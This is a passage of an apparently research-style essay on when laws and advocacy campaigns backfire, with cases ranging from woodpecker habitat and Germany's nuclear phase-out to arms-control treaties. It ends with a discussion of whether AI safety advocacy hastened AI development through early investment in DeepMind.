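Laws can backfire through evasion or substitution, when people dodge a rule or replace what it forbids with something worse. This can happen while the law remains in force and even popular. Laws can also backfire through political backlash, when angry voters or organised interests get a law repealed along with other protections. Evasion and substitution have done measurable harm. Political backlash clearly loses some politicians votes, but there is much less evidence that it makes the original problem worse.

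### Felling trees before the woodpeckers arrive

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 made it illegal to harm an endangered animal, and officials counted damage to its habitat as harm. The habitat restriction applied only to land where the animal already lived, so an owner whose trees might attract a protected bird could legally cut them down before it arrived.

Owners of pine forest in the American South had good reason to do so. The endangered red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old and may travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. Guidelines from 1985 required landowners to protect 60 to 300 acres of forest for each colony. Protecting 200 acres could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber sales.

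Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina surveyed in 1984 and 1990. They compared plots near many woodpecker colonies with plots near few or none, controlling for the age, type and value of the trees. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being cut down if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171, the average where the birds were most common.

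Over the six years, landowners cut down an estimated 5,000 to 15,000 extra acres of mature pine, enough to support 25 to 76 colonies in ideal conditions. A few owners probably did most of this. One of them, Ben Cone, began cutting his trees when they were 40 years old instead of 80.

Lueck and Michael could not say whether the law did more harm than good, because it also stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from felling their trees. In the Sandhills, where the birds were most common, private land held about 84 colonies, and early felling removed enough forest for another 21 to 67. The law reduced the habitat there only if, without it, owners would have cleared fewer than a quarter of the 84 sites on the low estimate, or fewer than four-fifths on the high one.

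The comparison has weaknesses too. For example, Lueck and Michael had no data on each plot's distance from a sawmill, and the effect was not statistically significant when they counted only colonies within five miles. But Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near the woodpeckers were more likely to cut their trees.

Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early felling in the 1990s, so it seems to have stopped. By then officials had roughly halved the acreage that owners had to protect. From 1995 they also promised owners who looked after their existing woodpeckers no further restrictions if more arrived. The timing suggests that the design of the earlier rules encouraged felling and that a better design largely solved the problem.

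People can also avoid a law by acting before it takes effect. In 1999, regulators in North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. Within a few months, landowners had drained 15 to 20 times as much wetland as they normally did in a year. Similarly, an AI company that expected a licensing law might hurry to release a model before the law took effect.

### Safer cars and riskier driving

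In the 1960s the US government began requiring carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, stronger windscreens and other safety equipment. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers responded by taking more risks. He compared trends in road deaths with economic and other trends, and concluded that the rules had not reduced total deaths because additional deaths outside cars had offset the lives saved inside them.

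Even if Peltzman was right, the car safety rules were useless overall rather than harmful, which Hirschman would have called futility. They backfired only for pedestrians and others outside the cars, who faced more dangerous driving without extra protection.

Later studies mostly contradicted Peltzman. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) reran his model with better data and found that car safety rules had saved many lives, with little or no sign of riskier driving. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) did find some riskier driving, but its effect was far smaller than the benefit of the safety equipment.

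Worse driving is unlikely to cancel the whole benefit of safety equipment such as padded dashboards. If the equipment makes a crash 30% less likely to kill the driver, drivers would have to crash about 43% more often for as many of them to die as before, and few people are likely to drive that much worse because their car is safer.

In a later interview, Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the study "a primitive piece of work". He pointed out that his critics accept that people adjust to safety rules and dispute only how much.

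### Replacing nuclear power with coal

A policy can do harm even when everyone obeys it. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan. An estimated 250,000 people protested against nuclear power across Germany in the following weeks. The government soon closed eight of the country's 17 reactors, and two more had closed by the end of 2017.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on data about electricity demand, fuel prices and power plants, then used it to predict each plant's hourly output with and without the reactor closures. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The researchers put the total cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution.

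An earlier draft estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), gave a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The number of deaths is uncertain because nobody can identify the people who died, so the researchers had to infer it from changes in pollution and estimates of how dangerous that pollution is.

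The estimate also depends on what the 2011 decision is compared with. An earlier government had planned to close every reactor by 2022, and Angela Merkel's government had extended that deadline before the accident. The decision would look less harmful when compared with the original plan than when compared with leaving the reactors open.

Closing the reactors also reduced the risk of a nuclear accident and the amount of waste to store. If an accident would cost €500 billion, the closures would have to prevent one every 60 to 170 years, a 0.6% to 1.6% chance each year, to be worth €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that policymakers could justify the closures only by greatly overestimating the risk or cost of an accident.

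The closures probably backfired if the campaigners wanted to protect people from the dangers of producing electricity in general, but if they aimed only to reduce the danger from nuclear power, they succeeded, and the extra pollution was a side effect.

Voters did not punish anyone for the harm done by Germany's nuclear phase-out. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) notes that 81% of Germans supported it in a 2015 survey. It suggests that people vividly imagine a nuclear accident but can rarely trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station. A campaign can therefore do serious harm without provoking a backlash that would alert its organisers.

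### Votes lost to wind turbines and a car ban

In 2009 the Liberal government of Ontario, Canada, passed a law that paid companies well for wind power and stopped local councils from blocking turbines. A poll the next year found that 90% of people supported wind energy in their region. But a small number of people strongly opposed the turbines and made sure the government knew, and more than 50 local groups campaigned against them.

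*Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (Stokes, 2015) compared changes in the Liberal vote in precincts with and without wind turbines. Stokes argued that the precincts with turbines were not already politically unusual, because companies had chosen sites mainly for their wind. In the 2011 election, the Liberals' share of the vote was about five percentage points lower than expected where a company had proposed a turbine and about ten points lower where one was running. The effect extended about three kilometres from the turbines. The national Liberal party, which was not responsible for the policy, lost much less support.

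Stokes estimated that the Liberals lost about 6,050 votes near wind turbines, which may not have cost them a seat. Still, they fell one seat short of a majority, newspapers blamed the turbines, and the government froze new wind projects in 2012. The study measured only these losses, not any votes the Liberals gained in cities from people who liked the policy.

A car ban in Milan had a similar effect. In July 2018 the city's centre-left mayor announced that the most polluting cars would be banned from most of the city on weekdays. The right-wing party Lega campaigned against the ban. Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*, surveyed 1,073 car owners. They mainly compared 293 people whose diesel cars were covered by the ban with 412 people whose cars were similar but not covered.

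Diesel and petrol owners might have voted differently even without the ban, so the researchers measured the gap between them among people with cars of the banned generation, then subtracted the corresponding gap among people with slightly newer cars, none of which were banned. They found that the ban made affected owners 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for Lega in the 2019 European election. About 24% of the whole sample voted for Lega.

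The owners seem to have objected to the cost, typically about €3,750 each, and had not turned against environmentalism. Those who received compensation from the city were no more likely to vote for Lega than people whose cars were unaffected, but they had to apply for the money, so they may have been different to start with. The survey also took place in January 2021, so people had to remember how they had voted 20 months earlier.

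The mayor's party did not lose a detectable number of votes among affected owners, and it may have gained some from other voters. If a tenth of voters owned banned cars, a 13.5-point shift to Lega among them would raise its overall vote share by 1.35 points. The mayor's party could gain as much if 1.5% of the other voters switched to it because they liked cleaner air. Colantone and colleagues did not try to measure whether other voters switched for this reason.

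### The missing backlash against gay rights

Before the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, commentators on the left and the right warned that moving too fast would turn the public against gay people. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who supported gay rights, had publicly expressed the same worry.

Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016), in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, looked for public backlash against gay rights in online experiments and in surveys taken around real court decisions. They surveyed more than 2,400 people in early June 2013, shortly before the Supreme Court ruled for gay rights in two cases, according to UCI News' *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*. They found no backlash among the public as a whole, evangelical Christians, or people already inclined to dislike gay people.

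Surveys taken before and after a ruling could miss a backlash if opinion was already becoming more favourable for other reasons. The experiments avoid this problem but measure only immediate reactions. Gay rights may also be unusual. *Backlash to Policy Decisions* (Traunmueller, 2022) reports an experiment in which decisions to let immigrants hold demonstrations did polarise citizens.

Bishin and colleagues measured opinion, but a small organised group can do a lot of damage without changing what most people think. In 2010, a year after Iowa's Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage, voters removed three of its judges, though same-sex marriage remained legal in the state. *Elite-led Mobilization and Gay Rights* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) attributes the opposition in this textbook case to leaders hostile to gay rights rather than to a spontaneous change in public feeling.

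### Losing votes, losing the law and making things worse

Public opposition undermines a law's purpose only if it changes what the government does. Milan's ban went ahead despite Lega's gains, whereas in France the "Yellow Vest" protests forced the government to abandon a fuel tax increase in 2018. The campaign for higher taxes failed, but it did not necessarily backfire, since France might not have raised the tax without it either.

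Ontario is a mixed case. The government stopped approving new turbines, but it also finished closing the province's coal power stations in 2014 (Bourgeois, 2020). The wind policy was meant to help replace coal, so it probably left emissions lower than they would have been without it.

A law that does some good before it is repealed backfires only if the backlash against it does more harm than the law did good. Suppose a climate law cuts emissions by 10 million tonnes a year for three years before a new government repeals it. The law has prevented 30 million tonnes of emissions. If the backlash elected that government, and the government also scrapped an older law that saved 5 million tonnes a year and kept it from being restored for eight years, the backlash would add 40 million tonnes and the newer law would have backfired. Colantone and colleagues warn that green policies could do this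 kind of harm by bringing hostile parties to power, but their study does not show that it has happened.

Whether a law survives seems to depend partly on whom it benefits and whom it burdens. Patashnik (2019), in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, argues that laws benefiting the general public are vulnerable because the people they help have little reason to organise in their defence, while the people they burden often have reason to organise against them. Fierce competition between political parties makes such laws more vulnerable. AI safety laws fit this description, since they would benefit nearly everyone and mainly burden a few companies.

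A law should therefore last longer if it gives someone a strong reason to defend it. *Self-reinforcing and self-undermining feedbacks in subnational climate policy implementation* (2020) cites British Columbia's carbon tax and a scheme to limit power-plant emissions in the eastern United States as laws that survived political upheaval. But British Columbia scrapped its carbon tax for consumers in 2025, after nearly 17 years. Ontario's wind policy also fits the pattern poorly, because it paid renewable energy companies generously and still failed to build a strong coalition of supporters.

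### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Researchers choose which laws to study, and one that backfired makes a much better paper than one that worked slightly less well than expected. Lueck and Michael chose the woodpecker partly because it had caused one of the most contentious conflicts over endangered species on private land. Its habitat was also valuable and easy to destroy. They warn that landowners may have less reason or ability to destroy the habitat of other species.

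This kind of selection can make backfire look common when it is rare. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 laws backfire. If researchers publish studies of half of those 30 but only one in 50 of the other 970, they will publish 15 studies of backfires and about 19 of other laws. Backfires would then make up 44% of the published studies, though only 3% of the laws backfired.

Nobody knows the real publication rates, so researchers cannot correct for them. Selection can also hide backfires. Few people would have looked for deaths from Germany's popular nuclear policy if economists had lacked detailed data on the country's power plants. And researchers can win attention by overturning a common belief, as Bishin and colleagues did when they found no backlash.

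There seems to be no count of how often laws backfire. The nearest equivalent, *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics* (Larsen 2019), reviewed 65 published studies of how policies affect the public. The effects varied widely and were larger on political participation than on other outcomes. But a policy can raise voter turnout without changing how well it achieves its aim, so a backfire rate cannot be calculated from these results.

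A proper count of how often laws backfire would need a list of laws that researchers chose without knowing how each one turned out. Hewitt and colleagues did something similar for advertising by using every experiment from one testing company. Even on the much narrower subject of how green policies affect elections, Colantone and colleagues found very little earlier research and named Stokes's study as the notable exception.

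## The historical record of arms-control campaigns

Historians have had decades to study campaigns against dangerous weapons. Many of these campaigns resemble AI safety work, because in both cases a few powerful states or companies control a new technology and each fears that its rivals will get ahead. Critics have accused several of the best-known campaigns of making the danger worse. Of seven such accusations, two are seriously disputed and five are unlikely to be right, mostly because the harm would probably have happened without the campaigns.

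### The letter that warned Roosevelt

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinted that Germany was already interested. Szilard wanted to keep Hitler from getting such a bomb first.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) gives the usual account, in which the letter led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Germany never came close to building one. According to Time, Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would never have lifted a finger".

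The historian Wellerstein doubts that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt mattered much (*A bomb without Einstein?*, 2014). Roosevelt had already heard about nuclear fission. The committee he set up after the letter mostly produced reports, and by early 1941 had concluded that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. The real push came from Britain, where a similar committee had found that a bomb would be much easier to make than the American committee thought. A British emissary persuaded Vannevar Bush, a senior American science administrator. Bush and several colleagues took over the work in late 1941 and sped it up.

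The letter therefore probably did not backfire. But the British work had also begun with a warning, from two refugee physicists who feared a German bomb. Such warnings probably did hasten the development of nuclear weapons, even if Einstein's was not the decisive one. As a group, they succeeded if the physicists wanted to stop Hitler from being the only one with a bomb, but backfired if the physicists wanted a world without nuclear weapons.

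Szilard had also tried to persuade physicists to keep their fission research secret. Katja Grace studied his efforts as a possible precedent for AI and found at best limited or ambiguous success, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025).

### Fewer battleships, more cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning large new fleets of battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. The treaty also limited the size of cruisers, which were smaller and faster, but not their number. Navies soon began building cruisers up to the size limit, and critics say the treaty merely moved the arms race from battleships to cruisers.

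This was a case of substitution, but the treaty backfired only if the extra cruisers did more harm than the battleships countries gave up would have done. A country that gave up ten 35,000-ton battleships would have had to build 35 extra 10,000-ton cruisers to match their tonnage. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then limited cruisers too.

The treaty failed to prevent a later arms race, but it is unlikely to have made that race worse. Critics also complain that it humiliated Japan, which had to accept three battleships for every five that Britain or the United States had, and which gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. But without the treaty, American industry could have outbuilt Japan by far more than five to three, and Japan's army, not its navy, seized Manchuria in 1931.

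### Disarmament campaigns and appeasement

British peace campaigners of the 1930s face a more serious charge, that they left Britain too weak to stop Hitler. In 1933, students at the Oxford Union voted that they would not fight for king and country. In 1934 and 1935, more than 11 million people answered the Peace Ballot, an unofficial referendum in which huge majorities supported disarmament by international agreement. Critics say this mood frightened politicians out of rearming and convinced Hitler that Britain would not fight.

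Sceptics still argue that arms control can be counterproductive. Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, cites the strategist Colin Gray's view that this is especially true for democracies that disarm while facing an aggressive state.

But most people who answered the Peace Ballot's question about using force said that countries should stop an aggressor by military means if necessary. The government had other reasons to rearm slowly, including the Depression and the Treasury's fear that heavy military spending would damage the economy. Britain began to rearm in the mid-1930s anyway.

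This accusation remains disputed, because campaigners and politicians both dreaded another war, which makes the campaigners' influence very hard to isolate. If the campaigners delayed rearmament by even a year, the harm could have been enormous.

### What the test ban and SALT I left out

In the 1950s radioactive fallout from nuclear tests alarmed people around the world, and campaigners called for an end to testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all tests except those underground. The two superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

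Critics of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty argue that it delayed a complete ban by removing the fallout that had made the public care about testing. Countries did not finish negotiating a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not come into force. The critics' argument resembles Teles and Schmitt's warning that a partial reform can exhaust the people pushing for more. But the negotiators had already tried for a complete ban and failed because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The likely alternative in 1963 was more testing in the open air. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, so it probably did not backfire.

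The SALT I agreements of 1972 left a similar gap. They limited the number of American and Soviet missiles but not how many warheads each missile could carry. Both countries fitted their missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets, a technology called MIRV. Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions* calls the missing warhead limit a loophole and says the two countries added 12,000 warheads over the next decade.

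Extra warheads on each missile made a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires its whole force can destroy only half of the other side's silos. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve. The Department of Defense's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, an official history, describes American fears in the 1970s that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles could do something like this.

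The United States started deploying MIRVs in 1970, two years before SALT I, so the agreement did not create them. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a historical study, describes how White House and Pentagon officials opposed a ban on MIRVs that the State Department's arms controllers wanted. These officials hoped to restore American superiority but underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up. Henry Kissinger, who led the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs, according to Arms Control Wonk (2016).

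Kissinger later defended SALT I in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, arguing that its limits matched the American force the Pentagon had chosen long before. He had an interest in defending it, but if he was right, the agreement hardly changed American plans. The ceiling on missiles may have given both sides another reason to add warheads, but they would probably have added them anyway, so the agreement is unlikely to have backfired. By Bavli's stricter standard, which compares a decision with the best available alternative, failing to ban MIRVs may still have been a serious error.

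### The germ-weapons ban and the secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, in April 1972, and then ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Britain's draft of the treaty included on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed them. Critics can therefore argue that the treaty disarmed the countries that complied with it and gave the Soviet Union an advantage.

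The order of events counts against this. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, before the treaty existed. The Soviet programme dated from 1928, and Soviet leaders approved its major expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, thinks the main push came from inside the country. Soviet biologists had fallen far behind the West, and some promised the army new weapons to get money for genetic engineering. Many military officials doubted that germ weapons were useful to a country with so many nuclear ones, and Nixon's decision may even have strengthened their case. This account is partly guesswork, because the documents on the Soviet decision are still secret and the scientists Zilinskas interviewed had not been senior enough to know how their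 leaders made it.

The treaty failed to stop the programme but probably did not cause it. The treaty also gave other countries grounds to complain. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow about the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

An American deception operation is a more plausible cause. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American research. Even after Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was still making germ weapons in secret. Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in a 2012 book that the deception may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet anthrax production, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg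 concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be right, since Soviet leaders might have decided to cheat for other reasons and then made more anthrax because of the deception.

### Atoms for Peace

The strongest candidate for a backfire is Atoms for Peace, a programme that President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1953. Under it, the United States and other countries would share civilian nuclear technology, and recipients would promise not to use it for weapons.

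The Carnegie Endowment (2006) calls Canada "the true mother of the Indian nuclear bomb". In 1955 Canada agreed to build a research reactor for India, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but made plutonium in it for the nuclear device it exploded in 1974.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 to examine whether India was typical. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training nuclear scientists, raised the risk.

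The causation could partly run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to seek agreements. Miller (2017) raises a different objection in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, arguing that reactors make it technically easier to build a bomb but also draw attention from foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors. They also make a country dependent on foreign fuel and equipment, so it has more to lose from sanctions.

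Miller compared how often countries started weapons programmes in a given year, from 1954 to 2000:

| Countries compared | Chance of starting a weapons programme each year |
|---|---|
| No working power reactor | 0.25% |
| A working power reactor | 0.17% |
| No power reactor working or under construction | 0.20% |
| A power reactor working or under construction | 0.51% |

The first comparison suggests that reactors slightly reduce the risk, and the second suggests that they more than double it. Neither difference is statistically significant. Miller then ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for factors such as wealth, industry and rivalries with other countries. None showed a significant effect, though the estimated effect was a reduction in risk in seven of them.

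These results rest on very few cases. Judging from Miller's percentages, only 15 weapons programmes began in the whole period, one of them in a country with a working power reactor. In the second comparison, a rough 95% confidence interval for the risk in countries with reactors runs from one-fifth lower than in countries without them to eight times higher. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited power to detect an effect.

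Miller counted power reactors, while Fuhrmann counted agreements on civilian nuclear help. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Civilian help could therefore encourage weapons programmes even if power reactors do not.

Atoms for Peace may have backfired in India and then become safer as governments learned from it. Kerr (2009) reports in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* that the United States set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports, in direct response to India's test. From 1978 the United States also required buyers of its nuclear technology to accept safeguards, such as inspections, at all of their nuclear facilities. Officials similarly fixed the woodpecker rules that had encouraged landowners to fell trees.

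People disagree about whether the Atoms for Peace programme as a whole backfired. Without it, fewer countries would have had reactors in the 1960s, but some might have built their own without international inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out those inspections, grew out of Eisenhower's proposal for the programme.

### Campaigns that people usually judge helpful

Peace activists deserve some credit for the 1963 test ban. The historian Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons, argues that public protest pushed reluctant governments towards the ban and made them more cautious about using the bomb. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that protest made American presidents more willing to negotiate than international events alone would have.

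Knopf's cases include the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s, which wanted the superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people joined its march in New York in June 1982. President Ronald Reagan never accepted a freeze, but he opened talks on reducing long-range missiles that month. Reagan's supporters argue that his military build-up brought the Soviet Union into negotiations, and that the treaties came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. The freeze movement probably helped to start the talks, but there is less reason to credit it with their results.

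Campaigners had a more direct influence on the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. A coalition of charities and activists worked with sympathetic governments to write it, and most of the world's countries joined. Recorded casualties fell considerably over the following 15 years, although the end of several wars and the clearing of old minefields would have reduced them even without a treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack, so the treaty could look less successful in 20 years.

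The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a strong record because it came with inspections. By 2023, its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons in 1990, before the treaty existed, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) study violations of this and other agreements to learn how to design similar ones for AI.

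### Why these cases give no percentage

Between zero and two of the seven efforts (0% to 29%) backfired, depending on whether the two disputed accusations are right. Adding the four campaigns that people usually judge helpful would lower the upper figure to 18%. These percentages have the same selection problem as the studies of laws, since the seven efforts became famous because someone accused them of backfiring.

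The cases differ in kind. Einstein's letter was a private warning, Atoms for Peace was a government programme, and SALT I was an agreement between superpowers. The 1963 test ban appears both as an alleged backfire and as a success for protesters.

Treaties are also a biased sample because governments sign them only in unusual conditions. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that countries often cannot agree because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal military secrets. The treaties that exist are therefore likely to cover weapons that are easier to inspect, or issues on which the two sides were already close to agreement.

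A single treaty can also be hard to judge. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) notes that historians have few documents from important participants such as the Soviet Union, and that states often use negotiations to gain an advantage over each other. The judgment may also depend on when it is made. *Arms control agreements*, a statistical thesis, finds that treaties seem to restrain military spending for about three years, after which countries build up their forces again.

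### How to make a fair count

To make a fair count, researchers would fix their list of campaigns before looking at how each turned out. They might include every organised campaign from 1900 to 2000 that asked a government to limit or ban a weapon. They would have to search newspapers and parliamentary records as well as lists of treaties, since most campaigns never get a treaty. If they found too many to study, they could take a random sample. They would also record each campaign's original aim and decide in advance when to judge it, perhaps 20 years after it began.

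Several historians would then study each campaign and estimate the probability that things would have gone better without it. They should not see each other's answers, because a confident or famous colleague could easily sway them. It would also help if each historian first read only the evidence from before the campaign and predicted what would have happened without it, because people who know how events turned out tend to think they could not have turned out differently.

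The researchers should publish the disagreements as well as the average. Suppose two historians each judge that ten out of 100 campaigns backfired, but only four campaigns are on both lists. They agree about 88 campaigns, but two people who each picked ten at random would agree about 82 on average. Researchers often report such results as kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. Here it is (88 − 82) / (100 − 82), or about 0.33, which is poor. The researchers should therefore report that both historians saw backfire in 4% of campaigns and at least one saw it in 16%.

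Nobody seems to have counted how often arms-control campaigns backfire, but parts of such a count exist. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database, first released in 2024, of arms-control agreements since 1817. Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, lists every agreement proposed after 1945, including those that never took effect, so the list isn't limited to agreements that governments accepted. Both are good places to start, but they list agreements, not the campaigns behind them.

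Lippert's study comes closest to judging a fixed list of agreements. It covers 22 agreements on conventional weapons in Europe since the First World War. Lippert scores each from 0 to 1, mainly by how long it lasted and whether its members went to war. By this measure, 13 succeeded, five partly succeeded and four failed. The Washington Naval Treaty scores 0.4, and the later London naval treaties score 0.

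These scores cannot give a backfire rate because the scale has no negative numbers, so an agreement that caused a war could score 0, the same as one that did nothing. A high score also does not mean that the agreement did any good. Lippert accepts that the agreements after the Second World War succeeded mostly for reasons unrelated to arms control. Only one researcher assigned the scores, so there is no measure of how much others would disagree.

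Even careful statistics may not show what would have happened without a treaty. Researchers have spent years trying to measure whether the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons, slowed their spread. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines whether this effect can be measured. Countries that do not want a bomb are more likely to join, so it is hard to tell whether membership changed any country's decision.

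### Applying the record to AI

Writers on AI already draw firm conclusions from this history. Trachtenberg (2025) calls faith in arms control "unsupported by history". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues for more arms control. It mostly uses nuclear weapons for comparison, partly because AI researchers already know something about nuclear deterrence. This familiarity makes the comparison easy to explain, but it doesn't show that nuclear weapons are the right reference class.

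Hatz reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and found them more useful for warnings and ideas than for policies to copy. One common warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead, and several writers expect China or others to see some AI proposals the same way. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy and is much harder to detect than a bomb factory.

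Inspections may be the most useful part of arms control for AI governance to copy. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the strongest widely used inspection system for each of three types of nuclear treaty had no known major failures, though weaker earlier systems did. Its author, who did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI, is cautiously optimistic about verifying limits on AI projects that need a great deal of computing power. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it.

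An AI agreement may also need a plan for ending. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed major arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover withdrawal by a single country. This gap matters more for a pause in AI development, which supporters usually intend to be temporary, than for a permanent ban on biological weapons.

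In April 2026, more than 20 teams spent two days studying AI governance with data from the Alva Myrdal Centre. According to the centre's *AMC Data*, one team scored how thoroughly different treaties check compliance, and another compared types of inspectors. Their work is useful for designing an agreement, but it does not measure whether past agreements did good or harm.

Lippert's results suggest caution about one kind of AI treaty. Four of the 22 agreements limited the forces of rival great powers without creating demilitarised zones or giving much authority to an outside body. Two failed completely and two partly succeeded. A deal in which the United States and China each capped their own computing power and checked each other's compliance would closely resemble these four. Such a deal might well collapse, but it would backfire only if the collapse left the two countries racing faster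 than they would have without the deal.

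## Whether AI safety work has sped up or worsened AI development

The most serious charge against AI safety is that its supporters helped start the companies now racing to build the technology they fear. According to Issawiki's *Unintended consequences of AI safety advocacy argument against AI safety*, the physicist Michael Nielsen said safety arguments had drawn many of the most talented people he knew into building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities in every area, or AGI). He thought this had probably sped up AI development and done little to make it safer.

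Supporters of AI safety clearly contributed to the founding or early growth of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is much harder to say what would have happened without their help.

### DeepMind's first investor

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's three founders, met at a lecture on AI safety, according to Yascha Mounk's interview with Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about the company. In 2010 they went to America to look for money. Millicosm's *Book Review* of Mallaby's book says that Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected AI to surpass humans, and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that such AI could be disastrous. Yudkowsky then introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, who put in about $2.25 million. Business Insider describes this as DeepMind's first significant investment.

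Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, had organised the conference. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) lists the introduction among the effects of MIRI's work that he and Soares now regard with "ambivalence or regret". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, also invested in DeepMind, but only in later rounds. He says in the forum exchange *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund ended up with about 1% of the company.

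Hassabis might have reached Thiel anyway. He said he had spent a year preparing for their meeting and had planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. But in 2010, few investors would back a company trying to build AGI. LessWrong's *Book review* of Mallaby's book says that Thiel liked DeepMind partly because it was an unfashionable bet, and that by late 2012 he considered it too expensive and too mainstream to invest more. If Hassabis had missed Thiel in 2010, he might have waited a year or two for another investor.

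Delaying DeepMind by two years would have delayed AI by less than that. University researchers were making rapid progress with neural networks, and Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014, could have hired many of the same people. The introduction owed something to enthusiasm about AI as well as fear of it. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky had started out wanting to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI.

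### OpenAI and the $30 million grant

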